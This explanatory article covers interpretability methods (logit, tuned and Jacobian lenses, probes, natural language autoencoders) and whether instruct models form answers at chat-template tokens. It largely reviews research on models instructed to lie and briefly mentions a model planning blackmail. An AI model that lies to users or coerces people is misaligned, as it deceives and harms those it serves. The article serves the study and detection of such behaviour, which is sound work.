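# Where instruction-tuned language models form their answers before producing output

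## Chat templates, token positions and layers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. The first, pre-training on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which extends whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the base model on requests paired with good responses. The resulting instruct model answers that the capital is Paris.

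Chat software adds a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's question, and an instruct model processes these before it produces its first visible word. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) found candidate answers in the middle of the network at these tokens, and proposed that a model instructed to lie uses the tokens as a scratchpad. Judging that proposal requires knowing which tokens these are and what the network can do at each of them.

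### The tokens between question and answer

A chat template is a rule that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing who wrote each message. Lambert lists three usual roles: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. When it is the model's turn, the template ends the sequence with an assistant header, and the model writes its reply from there.

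In Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes a 17-token prompt when there is no system message. The first token marks the start of the text. The next four open the user's turn: a start-of-header marker, the word "user", an end-of-header marker and a double line break. The question takes seven tokens, including the question mark. The last five are the template tokens: an end-of-turn marker, a start-of-header marker, the word "assistant", an end-of-header marker and a double line break.

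| Position | Token | Next token | What supplies the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | question mark | end-of-turn marker | the template |
| 13 | end-of-turn marker (no. 128009 in the vocabulary) | start-of-header marker | the template |
| 14 | start-of-header marker (no. 128006) | "assistant" | the template |
| 15 | "assistant" | end-of-header marker | the template |
| 16 | end-of-header marker (no. 128007) | double line break | the template |
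| 17 | double line break | first token of the response | the model |

The line break at position 17 is easy to miss. The sample prompts in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation appear to stop at the assistant header, but Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which describes the same format for Llama 3, says that newlines are part of it. The line break is clearer in code. Raschka's *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py* appends a double line break after every header, and the decoded example in PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* has one between the assistant header and the response. Huan and colleagues also place the question mark sixth from the end, which is correct only if one more token follows the header. When they disable parts of the network at the formatting tokens, which they call "dummy tokens", they do so at positions 13 to 16 and leave position 17 intact, which affects what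 their results can show.

Other model families follow much the same pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the question is followed by an end-of-message marker, a line break, a start-of-message marker, the word "assistant" and another line break, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* gives the sequence for Gemma models up to version 3 as an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and another line break. Gemma 4 uses new markers for the start and end of a turn but keeps the parts in the same order, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

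The last template token is defined by its position in the sequence, not by which symbol appears there. In models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, the template may extend past the assistant header. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes two examples. The template of QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team, ends by opening a reasoning block, so the first token the model generates is part of its reasoning, not its answer. When a user turns reasoning off in Qwen3, the template inserts an empty reasoning block after the assistant header, and the line break after that block becomes the last template token. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), which uses chat models to build numerical summaries of texts, takes this line break as its "answer position".

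### A grid of positions and layers

At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token. This vector is a list of numbers, also called a hidden state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) draw these vectors as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Huan and colleagues, has 32 layers, so the Australia prompt fills a grid of 17 positions by 32 layers.

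A column starts from a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention module, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer can only add to it, so to cancel something an earlier layer added, a layer has to add a vector that points in the opposite direction.

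The difference between the two modules lies in what they take in. In simplified notation, the equations that Meng and colleagues give for GPT models come to

$$a_i^{(l)} = \text{Attention}_l\big(\{\,h_j^{(l-1)} : j \le i\,\}\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = \text{MLP}_l\big(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP normalises its input, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. (Llama's MLP differs in detail but takes the same inputs.) It works only on the state at its own position. Attention at position $i$ gives a weight to each of the states at positions 1 to $i$ and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the state at position $i$. As *Attention Satisfies* (2023) points out, MLP layers capture no interaction between tokens, so information moves from one position to another only through attention.

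Attention at position $i$ takes inputs only from positions up to $i$, so template tokens after the question can use information from it, but not the reverse. In layer $l$, those inputs are the states output by layer $l-1$. Suppose a representation of "Canberra" forms at position 14 in layer 13. Position 17 can read it in any layer from 14 to 32. If it forms in layer 31, position 17 can read it only in layer 32. No other position can read what layer 32 itself adds at position 14, because no attention module follows. A candidate answer that appears only in the last few layers of an early template token therefore has very few ways to influence the response.

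"Earlier" here refers to token order. The hardware normally processes the 17 positions of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, so the computation at position 14 does not finish before the computation at position 17 begins.

### Discarded predictions and the last template token

To predict the next token, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix that turns a final-layer vector into one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and converts the logits to probabilities. It could do this at every position. At position 14 it would predict what follows a start-of-header marker, and a well-trained model will predict "assistant". This prediction isn't needed, because the template has already put "assistant" at position 15 and would have done so whatever the model predicted. *Reducing memory usage*, a change to the open-source library transformers, removed what its description calls "useless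 logits computation" during text generation.

Every later position, including all the tokens of the response, can attend to the states at position 14 in layers 1 to 31. Training can also shape those states to help predict later tokens. Lambert describes a common practice in instruction tuning called prompt masking, in which developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the error that training tries to reduce, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions. If the assistant header counts as part of the prompt, instruction tuning never corrects the prediction at position 14. It still adjusts the computation there, because errors in the response pass back through attention to the states the response used.

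Position 17, the last template token, differs from the other four because the model's output there is the first token of the response. By the top layer, the state must therefore contain that token in a form the unembedding can use. When a question calls for a one-word answer, finding the answer at this position is expected. It is an open question whether the answer is also present at the earlier positions, where the model's output is not part of the response.

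An experiment by Meng and colleagues shows the same contrast in a model without a chat template. They gave GPT-2 XL, a base model, 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as where the Space Needle is. They then added noise to the words that name the subject, which damages the answer, restored one state at a time from the undamaged run, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Restoring states in the late layers at the last token helped, which they call "unsurprising". They also found a second site, which they had not expected, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the single state at layer 15 of that token brought back 8.7. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at the subject, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They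 interpret this to mean that the MLPs recall the fact at the subject and attention in higher layers copies it to the last token.

If the same holds for the Australia prompt, the model would recall "Canberra" at position 11, the word "Australia", before the template begins. Attention could then move the answer directly to position 17. The template tokens might take part in this transfer, or they might only receive copies that nothing else uses.

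### Readable, computed there, used

Reports of answers at template tokens tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that someone can read an answer from the state at a position, that the model computed the answer there, and that the response depends on it.

Readability is the easiest to show. Researchers decode a state with either the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's vector to the unembedding, or a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact or an answer from the vector. But successful decoding can mean little. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying representations of future output, notes that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains every later state. The prompt and the model's weights already fix everything in the states at position 14, and a powerful enough probe may finish computing the answer itself. *Understanding AI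 from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds two more ways for a probe to mislead. It may detect a property that only correlates with the one of interest, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, or it may fit noise.

Showing that a model computed an answer at a position requires ruling out that the answer was computed earlier and attention only moved it there. A second question is why a model would compute something at a position where predicting the next token does not require it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because later positions will need it. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the next token, and some of that happens to be useful later. The paper found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and an amount it considers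 non-negligible in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) favored breadcrumbs after a test on Gemma 2. It fitted linear maps that forecast tokens up to five places further ahead, and the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these forecasts than features that serve the immediate prediction.

Template tokens don't fit neatly into either account. The token after the start-of-header marker at position 14 is always "assistant", and predicting it takes no knowledge of Australia. A trace of "Canberra" there therefore cannot be a breadcrumb of that prediction, which seems to favour pre-caching. But the trace could still be a by-product of a simpler pattern, that answers often follow questions in ordinary writing. The middle layers may predict an answer at any position after the question mark, and the last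 layers then replace it with the token the template requires.

To test whether the response depends on the answer, researchers remove a component's output (ablation) or replace it with a vector from another run (patching), and observe what the model produces. The results can contradict the probes in both directions, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in vision models that count objects in an image. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from the states for the parts of the image that contain the objects, yet patching those states no longer changed the model's prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction, although probes found little information about the count. A causal effect also doesn't prove that a position holds the answer, according to the same paper, because the position may only pass on some intermediate signal. *Decodability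 is Not Causality* (2026), which applies the distinction to truth representations in models instructed to deceive, cites two requirements from earlier work: an intervention should remove all of the property being studied and leave unrelated information alone. Setting a whole module's output to zero meets the first requirement far more easily than the second.

### Lying and error

Much of the work on template tokens compares true answers with false ones. In these experiments, lying means giving a false answer under an instruction or incentive to mislead, when the same model otherwise answers correctly. A false answer alone is not enough, since a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may just be wrong. This definition is based on behaviour, so it doesn't require a view on whether language models have beliefs or intentions.

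Huan and colleagues distinguish lying from honest error, which they call hallucination, using P(truth), the combined probability that a model gives to all correct answers. The hallucination rate is 1 − P(truth) when the model receives a plain question. The lying rate is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), measured on questions to which the model knows the answer. For one experiment, they kept only questions with a hallucination rate below 0.1 and a lying rate above 0.9, so that ignorance could explain very little of what the model got wrong.

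The measure counts anything other than the correct answer as a lie, including a refusal or gibberish. This matters little for an intact model on simple questions but much more when researchers disable parts of the network, and Huan and colleagues use a graded score for those experiments. The prompts also fit poorly with the paper's description of lying as knowingly stating a falsehood to serve an ulterior objective, as when a sales agent misleads its customers. In the experiments on template tokens, the prompt contains an order such as "Tell a lie or deceive the user", so a model that answers "Sydney" has followed its instructions without misleading anyone.

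## Tools for reading a prediction from a middle layer

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the state at each position and layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, none of which has a label such as "Canberra" or "Sydney". Researchers need a tool that turns the list into words to look for a candidate answer, correct or incorrect, at a template token. Lenses return a ranking of the model's vocabulary, probes return a label that the researcher chose in advance, and natural language autoencoders return a short text.

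### The logit lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and Huan and colleagues later used it to look for candidate answers at the template tokens. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, normalising the state from layer $l$ and applying the unembedding to it:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

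Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector to a standard size, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the result is what the model would output if the later layers added nothing.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, (7, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens. The norm step divides the state by its root mean square, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, which gives (1.4, 0.2). The row for "Canberra" in the unembedding is (2, 0), so its score is 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8. If the remaining layers then add (−6, 6), the final state is (1, 7) and the order of the scores reverses.

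| Token | Row in the unembedding | Middle layer: score, probability | Final layer: score, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | (2, 0) | 2.8, 72% | 0.4, 7% |
| "Sydney" | (1, 1) | 1.6, 22% | 1.6, 22% |
| "assistant" | (0, 2) | 0.4, 7% | 2.8, 72% |

If a candidate answer were present at an early template token, the lens would show "Canberra" in a middle layer while the model still output "assistant". The example also shows how a lens reading can be misleading. Nothing in the toy model computed "Sydney", but it gets 22% in both layers because its row lies between the other two. In real models the rows of related words can also point in similar directions, so a lens that shows one city may show others that played no part in the computation.

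The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out exactly the same computation, but the lens would return nonsense. Training discourages such rotations. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the lens often gave nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of a suitable kind, then good guesses. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the middle layers favoured "enormous" and "massive".

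Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens largely failed on other models, namely the GPT-Neo family, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token, which at position 15 would be "assistant". Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can favour some of them on every input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities from most middle layers differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

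### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues attributed these failures to changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for the changes with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the probabilities from layer $l$ match the model's final output as closely as possible over a large amount of text. The model's own weights stay fixed. A full set of corrections takes less than an hour to train on eight GPUs.

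The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the output better across the models tested. To check that it used the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens's predictions and erased them from the model's states. In one layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also carried over to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA, and worked about as well on chat data from Vicuna as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

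Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's own output so that training would not reward it for learning more than the model had learned. But a lens can also match that output by predicting the result of computation the model has not yet done. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the tuned lens on a prompt that required a model to get to "red" by way of "Mars". With layers numbered from 0 (the first) to 100 (the last), the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the logit lens showed "Mars" first. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

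This makes the tuned lens a poor tool for the early template tokens. The correct output at position 14 is always "assistant", so a lens fitted to chat data would learn to return "assistant" there whatever else the state contained. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar failure in ordinary text. On two sets of prompts where the next token was just a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts the model was known to need. If the tuned lens shows no candidate answer at a template token, that is weak evidence that none is there.

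### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies a state by a matrix before the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring the effects of small changes. If one number in the state at position $t$ of layer $l$ changes slightly, the final states at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$ change too. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of numbers. The J-lens uses its average:

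$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pre-training data. It gives one matrix per layer, which is 4,096 by 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

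In the two-number example, suppose a middle layer stores "Canberra" along the second axis and later layers swap the two axes. The state at the middle layer is then (1, 7), and the logit lens wrongly returns "assistant". The average Jacobian is the matrix that performs the swap. It turns the state into (7, 1), and the J-lens returns "Canberra".

A high J-lens score for a word means that the state tends to make that word more likely, either now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which applies the lens just before a model starts its response, warns against reading the scores as a prediction of the next token. Because the scores also reflect later output, the lens suits the template tokens, where the model cannot output "Canberra" at position 14 but can three positions later. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens can pick up a word unrelated to the text a model is copying. When they told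 Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top J-lens token in a range of layers halfway through the word "crookedly".

For a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model had to compute a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On two-step questions, erasing the J-lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They consider this a strength, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the steps leading to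 it.

#### Averages, single tokens and missing content

Averaging the Jacobian across contexts can hide its effects in particular cases. If a small change makes "Canberra" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) showed that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. The lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are large, stay steady over later tokens and are similar across contexts. A signal that matters only inside a chat template could therefore almost disappear, particularly as chat markers are probably rare in the text used to compute the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) partly addresses this by sorting the states at each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian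 separately for each.

The J-lens can only show a concept by name if the model's vocabulary has a single token for it. When a model was planning blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". Alibaba's Qwen models have single tokens for Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean", and these appeared in the J-lens when Qwen 3.6 27B processed ambiguous sentences. A model without such a token could represent the same thing, but the lens couldn't show it by name. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of which belongs to which.

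*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens cannot detect content that has no effect on the output. The lens's matrix consists entirely of effects on the output, so information that a model stores but doesn't use scores near zero. A word's absence from the readout is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the information. In roughly the first third of the network, the readout is mostly noise.

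#### Attempts to replicate the J-lens

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the J-lens paper at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared format and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He considers the lens useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects many false positives. He also explains why it behaves so differently from a fitted predictor such as the tuned lens. A fitted predictor picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept by the end of the network, including what later layers will compute from it. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation.

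When Nanda's team tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, the tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental errors or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step factual questions, changing the direction of the final answer worked better than changing that of the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related vectors, the same problem as with "Sydney" in the toy example.

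The J-lens did worse on GPT-2. It ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and did no better than the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the method, since Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens to be the worst predictor of the next token. Its worse results on tokens up to five places further ahead are stronger evidence, because those tokens are part of what it is supposed to capture. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. But these are small models from 2019, and neither test included a search for intermediate concepts.

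The same experiment exposed a weakness in rank scores, which many lens studies report. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top guesses for all 60 prompts came from only nine tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can get good ranks by placing them near the top without extracting anything from the state. Frequency could also distort a comparison of true and false answers, because "Sydney" is a much more common word than "Canberra".

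One safeguard is to compare each word with a control. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies both lenses at the last prompt token to test whether a model that gives in to a majority still represents its original premise. It counts how often the relevant concept ranks in the top 100 of the vocabulary and subtracts the same count for an unrelated concept. It also excludes the last layer, where both lenses return the model's output. Similar tests are possible on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Huan and colleagues, because *jspace-lenses* provides a ready-made J-lens for it.

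### Linear probes

Lenses can return any token in the vocabulary. A linear probe answers one question that the researcher sets beforehand, such as whether the response will be true. The researcher collects states from many prompts, labels each one and fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is high for the states labelled "true" and low for the others. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests the probe on states that it has not seen. Probes are cheap, and unlike lenses they can detect properties for which no token exists.

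A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but the model may not use it. Suppose that the third number in a state is 1 for questions about countries and 0 for all others, and that every later layer gives this number a weight of zero. A probe trained on a researcher's labels for the two kinds of question will use this number to separate them perfectly, but changing the number will not affect any answer.

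A probe can also learn to detect something other than the model's answer. If every prompt labelled "false" contains an instruction to lie and no prompt labelled "true" does, a probe at position 14 can reach full accuracy by detecting the instruction. It would then appear to predict a false answer before the model had computed any answer. To rule this out, a researcher could test the probe on prompts that contain the instruction but that the model answers truthfully.

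### Natural language autoencoders

Single words and yes-or-no labels leave out most of what a sentence can express. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced in May 2026, translate a state into a short English text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the state in the place where a word's vector would normally enter the network, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to produce the original state. Training reduces the distance between the original and the reconstruction:

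$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2, \qquad \hat{h} = \text{reconstructor}\big(\text{verbalizer}(h)\big)$$

This objective doesn't require readable English, since the two copies could use a code that people can't read. Anthropic therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the text leading up to each state, and later penalised it for departing from that style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation among states. Each of these NLAs covers one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

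In one test, a Claude model had to complete a couplet, and the description of its state at the line break included a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Other descriptions were false, and one included a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic advises readers to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for each state.

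Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more basic criticism of the score in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the state, just as a catalogue number identifies a book without describing it. Earlier work supports the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system picked out the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

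The problem is especially serious for candidate answers. The verbalizer is a full copy of a language model, so it can produce the capital of Australia without reading it from the state. If the state at position 14 contained only the question, the verbalizer could still add "Canberra" to the description. That word could help the reconstructor recover a state about Australia's capital, which would improve the score even though the original state never contained the answer.

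### "Canberra" at position 14

Suppose the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first at position 14 of the Australia prompt, in layer 20. The state points strongly in the direction that the unembedding associates with "Canberra", and the model would output that word if layers 21 to 32 added nothing. This is better evidence than a description from an NLA, because the unembedding is a fixed matrix that was not trained on the researcher's labels and can do little to compute the answer itself.

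"Canberra" may still be an association rather than a candidate answer, because any question about Australia could bring it up. A researcher can check by asking for Australia's largest city instead. If "Canberra" ranks just as high, its presence has little to do with the answer. The word could also appear by chance. Five template tokens and 32 layers give 160 rankings, so reading the top ten words in each gives 1,600 places to find a plausible city. Counting how often "Ottawa" appears in the same places gives a baseline.

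Even if "Canberra" passes these checks, no lens can show whether the model computed it at position 14 or copied it there from the question, or whether the response depends on it. The J-lens comes closest to showing dependence because its matrix consists of measured effects, but those effects are averages over other texts. Only ablation or patching at position 14 can show whether the response to this prompt depends on "Canberra".

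## Candidate answers visible at the template tokens

Huan and colleagues looked for candidate answers in a lying model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one prompt, they told it to answer in one word and to lie or deceive the user, then asked for the capital of Australia. They applied the logit lens at each layer and position and recorded the top token and the entropy of the lens's probabilities, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens.

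The extra sentences come before the question, so the prompt still ends with a question mark and five template tokens. These six tokens come later in the sequence than in the plain question, but they can keep the labels 12 to 17.

### The lying run

At the question mark (position 12), the lens returned "Canberra" in the late layers, with an entropy of about 2. At the start-of-header marker (position 14), the leading words included the false answers "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with an entropy of about 6. At the last template token (position 17), the lens returned "Melbourne", which was the model's response. At positions 12 and 14, the prediction changed to the template's next token only in the last layer. Huan and colleagues call candidate answers that appear before the response "rehearsal". They suggest that a significant part of the computation that forms a lie may happen at the template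 tokens.

The entropies give some idea of how definite these predictions were. The formula is

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that the lens gives to token $w$. An entropy of 2 is what four equally likely tokens would produce with logarithms to base 2, or about seven tokens with natural logarithms. (Huan and colleagues give no unit.) It can also go with a clear favourite. If the lens gave "Canberra" 75% and spread the rest evenly over 32 other tokens, the entropy would be about 2 bits.

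An entropy of 6 corresponds to 64 equally likely tokens in base 2, or about 400 with natural logarithms. Three cities alone can't produce an entropy above 1.6, so at position 14 the lens must have given much of the probability to other tokens. Huan and colleagues describe the model as hesitating among several possible lies, but the lens output may reflect something vaguer, such as the general idea of a well-known city. New York, one of the three cities they list for this position, isn't in Australia, and the list doesn't include Melbourne, the eventual response.

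The last token is the double line break, which the appendix mislabels as a start-of-header marker. "Melbourne" is therefore the response itself, not an early sign of it, and even the runners-up at that position are unsurprising. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport or a country, and name it. Across 14 categories, the J-lens at the colon just before the name ranked ten candidates in much the same order as the model's output did.

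### The truthful run

Huan and colleagues also applied the lens when the model had not been told to lie. Candidate answers again appeared in the late layers before the last layer switched to the template's token. They write in the appendix that rehearsal is not unique to lying, and in the main text that it occurs at many tokens in the truthful run. So a candidate answer at a template token does not indicate that the model is about to lie.

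The lens showed candidate answers at the template tokens in both runs, but the answers differed. In the lying run, it showed the true answer at the question mark and false ones from the template tokens onward. This change led Huan and colleagues to study the template tokens more closely. The main text could easily give the impression that rehearsal is specific to lying, because it introduces rehearsal as something that happens when the model is told to lie, and the caption for the lying run says that the model uses the template tokens "to partially form the lies". Huan and colleagues also claim that the tokens serve as a scratchpad for lies but not for true answers, which they base on ablations and not on the lens.

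"Canberra" appears at the question mark even though the order to lie comes earlier in the prompt and attention at the question mark can take it into account. The model may retrieve the true answer in order to avoid it. Or the state at the question mark may have little to do with the assistant's response and only reflect how often answers follow questions in ordinary text. The assistant's turn doesn't begin until the header, so the order to lie might start to affect the prediction there.

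A habit of this kind would make the reading at position 12 much less interesting. It explains the reading at position 14 less well, because ordinary text doesn't contain start-of-header markers. But attention could carry the prediction over from the question mark two tokens earlier, and the instruction to lie could then change the predicted city. The lens readings fit this account about as well as they fit the scratchpad account.

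*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result at a question mark in another model, Gemma-3-4B-it, which was not told to lie. The prompt asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and ended with "Think step by step." At the question mark, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 of 34 with the J-lens and from layer 27 with the logit lens. The final sentence of the prompt separated the question mark from the template that followed, so a candidate answer can appear at a token outside the template.

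### Missing counts

Huan and colleagues illustrate rehearsal with one lying run and one truthful run. They write that similar observations hold regardless of the exact prompts and questions, but they don't report how many they tried or how often a candidate answer appeared. Most of their ablation results are averages across 200 prompts. They also repeated the ablations on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but report no lens readings for that model.

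It would be useful to count how often the top word at each early template token is the right kind of answer, and how often it matches the model's response to the same question or to other questions about capitals. If the top words matched responses to their own questions no more often than responses to the others, "Sydney" at position 14 in the Australia question would suggest the topic "cities" rather than a candidate answer.

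Even a careful count would miss some cases. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, points out that information the model relies on may never become the top token in a logit lens.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the Australia experiment on a large set of questions, or to have counted candidate answers at the template tokens alone. In the closest experiment, Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions to answer step by step, 100 of each of four types, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first in any layer, at any token before the written reasoning began.

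As a control, they did the same for a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon when the right answer was Madrid. When a question had several wrong answers, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

| Type of question | Correct answers (of 100) | Right answer ranked first, logit lens | Right answer ranked first, J-lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
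| Two linked facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The wrong answer had as many chances as the right one to rank first by luck, so the gap between them is good evidence that Gemma had often computed the answer, or something close to it, before it wrote any reasoning. The ordering puzzles are an exception, because the wrong answers there, which were objects named in the prompt, ranked first more often than the right ones. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the order as it writes.

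This test is stricter than the Australia prompt in one respect, because the response began with reasoning. The model did not have to output the answer at the last template token, so finding it there would still be informative. But the count pools every token of the prompt, so the 92% for single facts may come mostly from question marks and other tokens in the user's message, with the template tokens adding little or nothing. The count also covers only one model and only truthful answers.

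### Readable words and the final answer

Zahedi and colleagues did not test whether the model used the answers in this count. Another of their experiments shows why that test is needed. When Gemma-3-4B-it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens shows "Texas" at both "Dallas" and the last token. They replaced the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at "Dallas", and made similar swaps for other cities. The model then named the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with at most 8% when they made the swap at the last token. The model worked out the capital from "Texas" at "Dallas" rather than the copy at the last token. A city name at position 14 could also be an unused copy.

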